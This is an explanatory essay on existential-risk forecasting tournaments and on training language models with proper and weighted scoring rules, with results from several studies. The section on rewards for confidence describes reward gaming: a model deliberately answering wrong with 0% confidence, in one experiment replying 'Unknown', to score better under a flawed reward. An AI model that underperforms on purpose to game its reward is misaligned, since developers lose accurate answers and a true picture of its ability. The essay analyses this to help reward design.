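The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

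The overall medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the medians for AI come from an analysis Hadshar wrote with the institute. The experts in the AI rows are AI specialists.

| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
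| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they faced little risk of an embarrassing result on questions about the distant future. The experts may also not represent their fields. Readers discussing the announcement online noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives existential risks high priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

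By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
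|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on how fast AI improved, so they are closer to one result than to four independent ones. One result would favor the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, while four independent results would favor them by about 65 to 1. The results also concern what AI can do, and someone can expect rapid progress without expecting a catastrophe. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected carbon-capture plants to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

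The camps were similarly accurate on the 38 questions, and the correlation between accuracy and beliefs about each long-term risk was close to zero. This is weak evidence, because the questions were unlikely to reveal a difference. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The answers to the next large group of questions will be known in 2030.

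Participants with better reciprocal scores, meaning they predicted others' forecasts more accurately, gave lower estimates of every risk. The top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score, only five people, put extinction from AI at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. People may also assume that others think as they do. If so, anyone with an unusually high estimate would tend to get a poor reciprocal score, whether or not the estimate was right.

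### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Some forecasts contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong whatever happens. For example, extinction can't be more likely than a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and an event can't be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2050. Suppose someone gives the catastrophe a 3% chance and extinction a 5% chance. Changing both to 4% improves the total Brier score whether neither happens, only the catastrophe happens, or both happen. An evaluator can therefore mark down the original pair without waiting for an outcome.

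Such contradictions are not rare. In the online test of reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues excluded 72 of the original 1,479 participants for giving percentiles in an impossible order on at least two questions.

The wording of a question can also cause contradictions. Readers of the tournament report pointed out that in the institute's survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when people were asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants. Asking the same participants in both formats would test this.

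Evaluators should apply these checks to individuals, because a group's medians can look inconsistent even when each member's forecasts are consistent. The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, but their median estimate for all causes was 1%. Other causes may explain some of the gap, but the medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total. If one person sees a 3% risk from AI only, another sees a 3% risk from nuclear war only, and a third sees no risk at all, the median is zero for each cause and 3% for the total.

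The questions must also match exactly. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 1% for extinction from any cause by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace all human labor, arrived by 2070. Their median for extinction caused by AI, without that condition, was 0.225%. Because the first question included other causes of extinction, the two medians don't imply that superforecasters gave such AI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070.

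Consistency is a low bar. A forecaster who gives every catastrophe a probability of zero passes all these checks.

### From a failure rate to a forecast of harm

Suppose a model produces a billion responses a day, and one in a billion gives usable instructions for making a pathogen. If the test inputs resemble real use, importance sampling, splitting or extreme-value forecasts could support the claim that the model gives such instructions about once a day. These methods can't show how many people would die, because that depends on who receives the instructions, what else they need, whether anyone stops them and how far the disease spreads.

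Suppose researchers know the failure rate to within a factor of ten in either direction, and they think the chance that one such response leads to an outbreak is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million. The expected number of outbreaks is uncertain by a factor of a million. Measuring the failure rate perfectly would reduce that factor to 10,000, and the size of an outbreak would still be unknown.

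The rest of the forecast depends on human judgment, which is harder to check. A good record of forecasting local outbreaks is a reason to trust someone's forecasts of similar outbreaks. Consistent answers show that a forecaster has avoided certain mistakes, and a high reciprocal score shows that they can predict what other forecasters think. None of these checks can establish whether the experts' 6% or the superforecasters' 1% is closer to the true risk of extinction. A developer that publishes a risk estimate should therefore report the measured failure rate separately from the judged harm, so that readers can substitute their own estimate of the harm.

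## Using a weighted score to train a model

A score can also be used to train a model, by repeatedly adjusting the model to improve its average score. A developer who cares about rare disasters might train on a weighted score from the start. The score still has to be proper, or training will push the model away from honest probabilities. But two proper scores can produce different models, and some common training methods cancel the weights or make a proper score improper.

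### Why two proper scores train different models

Under every strictly proper score, the best forecast is the true distribution. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent that distribution in every case, the choice of score would hardly matter. Real models have limited flexibility, data and training steps, so the choice can matter.

Wessel and colleagues simulate a model with limited flexibility, which can only blend two flawed forecasts. The first is calibrated overall but wrong about large outcomes. The second is right about large outcomes but too spread out below the center. With 100,000 outcomes, the best blend under the log score gives the first forecast 72% of the weight. As they add more of the censored likelihood score, which emphasizes the largest 5% of outcomes, the best blend shifts toward the second forecast. More data wouldn't make the best blend the same under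 both scores, because no blend is right everywhere.

Scores also differ in how strongly they correct an error. For yes-or-no events, each smooth proper score corresponds to a weight $w(t)$ on users' decision thresholds, as explained earlier. If the true probability is $q$ and the model says $p$, the expected score improves as $p$ rises at the rate

$$w(p)\,(q-p).$$

The gradient's sign depends only on whether the forecast is too low or too high, so training on any of these scores moves the forecast toward the true probability. The gradient's size depends on $w(p)$, which is 2 for the Brier score and $1/(p(1-p))$ for the log score. If the forecast is 0.1% and the true probability is 1%, the log score's gradient is about 500 times as large as the Brier score's. Raising the learning rate would enlarge the Brier score's updates by the same factor at every probability, so it wouldn't shift the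 balance between rare and common events. Errors with small gradients may remain when training stops.

The log score's strong pull on the model is a drawback when data are scarce, because after a surprise, even one that was just bad luck, it moves the model much further.

### Five rewards for one language model

Turtel and colleagues, including Tetlock, tested how much the choice of score matters. They used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events. The model answered each question eight times, and a proper score determined the reward for each forecast. Training then made the reasoning behind above-average forecasts more likely.

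They repeated this with five scores: the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score (another strictly proper rule) and two from the beta family. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to low probabilities and Beta(8,8) to probabilities near 50%. These are the results on 965 other questions. Lower is better except for the AUROC, and the last column grades every model with the Beta(2,8) score.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | Beta(2,8) score |
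|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 0.0996 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 0.0993 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 0.1003 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 0.1017 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 0.1093 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 0.1067 |

Training clearly helped, with a 95% interval of 0.012 to 0.031 for the Brier-trained model's improvement. The differences among the first four rewards are much less certain, because most of the results come from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues trained three more models with each of the two leading rewards, the order reversed, with the log-trained models averaging 0.1651 and the Brier-trained models 0.1662. The three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the gap between the Brier and Beta(2,8) rewards in the table.

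One difference persisted across the repeated runs. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split forecasting errors into bias, random noise and missing information. The Brier reward produced forecasts that contained more information about the outcome, while the log reward produced forecasts with less bias and noise. A user can reduce noise by asking the same question several times and taking the median answer. With five answers, the Brier-trained model in the table improved to 0.1610 and the log-trained model to 0.1627.

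Training on a score didn't guarantee the best result on that score. The Beta(2,8) model came first on its own measure when one answer per question was counted, but third when all five were. The Beta(8,8) model scored worse than the untrained model on the Beta(2,8) measure. A likely reason is that Beta(8,8) hardly corrects low forecasts, and most events in the data didn't happen. At a forecast of 10%, its correction is about 800 times weaker than the Brier score's.

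Beta(2,8) doesn't emphasize disasters either. It pulls harder than the Brier score only for forecasts between about 4% and 28%, and at 0.1% its pull is 1/28 as strong. About 27% of the training events happened, and Turtel and colleagues clipped all forecasts to at least 0.1%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about training for rare catastrophes. Three of the five researchers also work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software produced the questions, so a replication on other data would be valuable.

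### Dividing by the spread cancels the weight

The training method in that experiment is a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular form of reinforcement learning for language models. In the standard version, if a model's answers to one question earn rewards $R_1,\dots,R_n$, with mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the training signal for answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

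where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the developer gives the question a stake weight $W$, so every reward becomes $W R_i$. The mean becomes $W\bar R$ and the standard deviation becomes $W\sigma$. The new signal is

$$\frac{W R_i-W\bar R}{W\sigma+\epsilon}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma+\epsilon/W}\approx A_i.$$

The weight cancels out, except for a negligible effect on $\epsilon$. A developer could give a dam failure a weight of 1,000 and train practically the same model as without it. If the training program only subtracts the mean, the signal is $W(R_i-\bar R)$, which still includes the weight.

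Dividing by the spread also distorts the probabilities. Suppose a model's answers to a question are all close to 1%. Under any smooth proper score, their rewards differ 99 times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. If the true chance is 1%, the event happens in one case out of 100, and the strong upward push in that case balances the weak downward pushes in the other 99. Dividing by the spread makes all the pushes about the same size, so the 99 downward pushes outweigh the upward one and the forecasts fall toward zero.

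Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove a general version. For large groups of answers, dividing by the spread replaces the true probability $q_k$ of each outcome $k$ with a target proportional to

$$\frac{q_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the rewards when outcome $k$ happens. In the 1% example, the target is about 1 in 9,800, and it falls further as the forecasts fall. This is outcome weighting again, this time against the rare event.

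In experiments with the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air, Ye and colleagues found that dividing by the spread made both the Brier score and the log score progressively worse, whichever was used as the reward. The model became overconfident, but its top choice was right about as often as before, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Ye and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues therefore both subtract the mean without dividing. Training on high-stakes questions more often also preserves the stakes, because dividing can't change how often a question appears. But dividing would still distort the probabilities.

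### Floors

Clipping forecasts at a floor removes the incentive to distinguish between risks below it. Clipping the score instead of the forecast is worse. For example, a program might calculate the log score from the probability the forecast gave to what happened, raising that probability to 0.1% if it is lower. A forecast of zero then earns a perfect score when nothing happens and receives only a limited penalty when the event occurs. Ye and colleagues show that this score is improper, because when the true probability is below the floor, forecasting zero has a better expected score than forecasting the true probability.

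The problem extends somewhat above the floor. If the floor is $c$ and the true probability $q$ is small, forecasting $q$ has an expected penalty of about $q\ln(1/q)+q$, while forecasting zero has an expected penalty of $q\ln(1/c)$. The penalty for forecasting zero is lower whenever $q$ is below about $2.7c$. With a floor of 0.1%, a model therefore earns a higher expected reward by forecasting zero for every risk below about 0.27%. Clipping the forecast first, and using the clipped value for both outcomes, avoids this.

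### Rare, large weights make training noisy

Suppose 1% of the training questions have a stake weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1. In batches of 32 questions, the size that Turtel and colleagues used, 72% of batches would contain no high-stakes question. In a batch with exactly one high-stakes question, that question would have 76% of the total weight. Most updates to the model would therefore come from ordinary questions alone, with an occasional large update driven mainly by a high-stakes question.

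If each high-stakes question also has a 1% chance of a disaster, a run of 200 batches would include about 64 such questions, with a 53% chance that no disaster happened. Training would then only push the model's forecasts down. If a disaster did happen, the upward push from a 1% forecast would be about 9,900 times as strong as the downward push from an ordinary question with the same forecast where the event didn't happen. Many training programs limit the size of each update, which would weaken the rare upward pushes but not the frequent downward ones.

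Learning from outcomes can be difficult even without large weights. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) measured the effect of luck using school math problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of a small model learned from the correct answers. For a second version, Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with a random outcome of 0 or 100. A third version earned rewards only for using the right format. After 512 problems, the first version got about 75% of the answers right. The second got about 65% on average, slightly worse than the third, which got about 67.5% without learning anything about the answers.

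Levy also trained models on the outcomes of real forecasting questions, and the models ended up forecasting 50% every time. In a note added in 2026, Levy regrets dividing rewards by their spread and says that this weakens the results. But that division usually pushes forecasts toward 0% or 100%, so it doesn't obviously explain why the models settled on 50%. Later successes with larger models show that outcomes can be a useful signal, at least when the events are fairly common.

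One way to reduce the noise is to draw high-stakes questions ten times as often and cut their weight from 100 to 10. Only about 5% of batches would then contain no high-stakes questions. This helps most when there are enough different high-stakes questions, because a model that sees the same few repeatedly learns their particular outcomes.

Ye and colleagues create several training tasks from each event by asking for forecasts on different dates before the answer is known, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks. On a test of later events, the model's Brier score, summed over all answer options, was 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a model trained on one date per event. The gain was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. But forecasts of the same event share one outcome, so this method doesn't increase the number of disasters in the training data.

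A third option is to replace the outcome with an estimated probability. Levy trained small models to match the prices of 512 questions on the prediction market Polymarket. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This shows that the small model learned to imitate the market, but it doesn't show that the model forecast better than the market. If traders ignore a disaster, a model trained on their prices will learn to ignore it too.

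### Rewards for being right and for being honest

A forecaster usually can't change whether a dam fails, but a model that states its confidence in its own answer can get a perfect Brier score by deliberately answering wrong with 0% confidence. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a method from Damani and colleagues, addresses this by adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer. With confidence $c$, the model earns $1-(1-c)^2$ if it is right and $-c^2$ if it is wrong. If its answer has probability $p$ of being right, honestly reporting $c = p$ gives an expected reward of $p^2$, which is higher for answers more likely to be right.

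Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, analyze what happens when the confidence score gets a different weight from the reward for a correct answer. If the Brier part has a weight of $k$, a model that gives its best answer with honest confidence earns on average

$$p-k\,p(1-p).$$

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. When the weight $k$ on the confidence score is above 1, this is better than trying to answer correctly whenever the model's chance $p$ of being right is below $1-1/k$. With a weight of 2, deliberate failure scores higher on average for any question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right. If a developer multiplied only the confidence score by a stake weight of 100, deliberate failure would score higher unless the model was at least 99% sure, so the stake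 weight has to multiply the whole reward.

Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with several such rewards. One dataset asks questions about a set of documents after the researchers have removed two of them at random, so some questions are very hard to answer. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
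| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correct answers plus Brier score, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correct answers plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. As the formula predicts, the weight of 2 did the most damage, in relative terms, on the hardest questions. It reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of math problems but had practically no effect on another. A bad incentive doesn't always change behavior, so a short trial run could miss it.

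There is a safe way to emphasize answers that require high confidence. Imagine a quiz that pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than $t$ sure. Adding up these quizzes over all values of $t$, with weights $w(t)$, gives

$$\text{right: }\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad \text{wrong: }-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

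Tan and colleagues prove that if the weights are non-negative and the integrals are finite, a model can't gain by failing deliberately. RLCR is the case $w(t)=2(1-t)$. To emphasize questions on which a wrong answer loses 99 times as much as a right answer gains, a developer would add weight around $t=0.99$.

### Wind forecasts with a weighted loss

Weather researchers have tested weighted training more directly. Wessel and colleagues report that in their earlier work, training with weighted scores usually improved forecasts in the region of interest but made them worse overall. In the British wind study, they compared two ways of improving forecasts of winds above 12.5 meters per second. Both add a second term to the ordinary CRPS.

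The first adds a threshold-weighted CRPS, multiplied by a constant $\gamma$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)+\gamma\,\text{twCRPS}(F,y).$$

With $\gamma=5$, wind speed thresholds above 12.5 get six times the weight of lower ones. The sum is strictly proper, but a model trained on the threshold-weighted part alone could divide probability among ordinary wind speeds in almost any way.

The second way adds a penalty for failing the tail calibration check described earlier. This penalty is not a proper score, because it measures a whole set of forecasts and doesn't reward them for being informative. A perfect forecast has an expected penalty close to zero, so adding the penalty wouldn't change the best solution with unlimited data and a fully flexible model. With a limited model, the penalty can favor forecasts that pass the check but are less informative about each day.

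These are the percentage improvements over training on the CRPS alone, with $\gamma=5$ in each case. Negative numbers mean the forecasts became worse.

| Model and added term | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula, weighted CRPS | −0.1 | +0.1 | −14 | +45 |
| Simple formula, tail penalty | −4.8 | −1.2 | −187 | +65 |
| Neural network, weighted CRPS | −0.1 | +0.3 | +10 | +49 |
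| Neural network, tail penalty | −0.1 | −0.7 | −16 | +2 |
| Generative model, weighted CRPS | −0.2 | +0.4 | +1 | +49 |
| Generative model, tail penalty | −1.0 | −2.0 | −42 | +57 |

The weighted CRPS looks like the better choice. It nearly halved the tail calibration error of all three models and cost at most 0.2% in overall CRPS. The penalty improved tail calibration more for two of the models, but it made the threshold-weighted CRPS worse for all three. (The 187% figure sounds more alarming than it is. The simple formula was well calibrated overall to begin with, and in absolute terms its gain in the tail was larger than its loss elsewhere.)

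But training on the weighted CRPS improved the weighted CRPS itself by less than half a percent. It made the predicted chances of strong winds more accurate on average, but didn't make the forecasts much better at distinguishing windy days from other days.

Wessel and colleagues also trained the neural network 100 times on the ordinary CRPS, changing only the random numbers used in training. The 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their calibration in the tail ranged from reasonable to very poor. Both added terms reduced this variation. If a developer trains one model and checks only its average score, its calibration in the tail depends largely on chance.

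### A weighted loss for air traffic control

The largest reported gains come from a loss that isn't proper. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained language models to extract the important details from controllers' instructions to pilots. Errors on altitudes, headings, runways and aircraft call signs counted most in training. On 500 test instructions, they compared this with ordinary training of the same model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B.

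| Measure | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted accuracy on details (F1) | 0.700 | 0.772 |
| Safety-weighted score | 0.515 | 0.686 |
| Instructions with everything right | 39.6% | 58.4% |
| Headings found | 20.8% | 67.7% |

The safety-weighted score falls close to zero when the model gets a critical detail wrong, such as flight level 250 instead of 240. Training used similar weights, so an improvement on that score is unsurprising. But the unweighted measure improved too, so the model didn't simply get better at important details at the expense of minor ones. Ordinary training may have put too much weight on unimportant words. This is one comparison on one model, and other models might gain less.

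In a second task, the model judges whether a pilot has repeated an instruction correctly. Chang and colleagues gave training examples a weight of 2.0 if the true risk was extreme and 0.7 if the pilot had made no mistake. These weights depend on the right answer, so this is outcome weighting, like the class weights described earlier. If a message has a 10% chance of containing an extreme error and otherwise contains none, the loss favors a report of

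$$\frac{2.0\times0.1}{2.0\times0.1+0.7\times0.9}\approx24\%.$$

This does little harm when the text determines the answer, because the formula leaves probabilities of 0% and 100% unchanged. The text mostly determines the answer in both air traffic tasks, but not in forecasting, where the same loss would inflate the estimate of every uncertain risk.

After training, Qwen3-8B assigned the right risk level in 90.6% of test cases, up from 38.2%, but it still underestimated the risk in 8.3%. Chang and colleagues don't report results for an unweighted loss on this task, so the improvement could come from the training examples rather than the weighting.

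### A procedure

1. Set the stake weights from facts known before the outcome, and multiply the whole reward by them. Check that the training program doesn't divide rewards by their spread within each question. If a few questions have very large weights, draw them more often and reduce their weights to match.

2. Train on a mixed loss, made up of an ordinary strictly proper score plus a weighted proper score for the region that matters. For yes-or-no events, the second score could come from the beta family, centered on the probability at which users would act. Choose any floor well below that probability, and apply it to the forecast, not the score.

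3. Train several copies with different random seeds, including some without weights. The unweighted copies may win even on the weighted score, as the log-trained model did on the Beta(2,8) measure. Autor and colleagues likewise got better results by training without weights and adjusting the outputs afterward.

4. Choose $\gamma$, the weight on the second score, by comparing several values on data that the model hasn't trained on. It has no natural scale, because the two scores can differ greatly in size. Decide in advance how much accuracy on ordinary cases to give up, for example at most a 1% worse CRPS, and pick the model with the best weighted score within that limit.

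5. Recalibrate the chosen model on another set of cases, with events at their real frequency. A model that has traded accuracy between regions may be too high or too low on average. Use a simple correction if disasters are scarce, since a flexible one would mostly fit luck.

6. Test the final version on later cases that played no part in the earlier steps. Score the body and the tail separately, and repeat the tail calibration check. A correction that improves average calibration can make the tail worse, because nearly all the cases behind it are ordinary ones.
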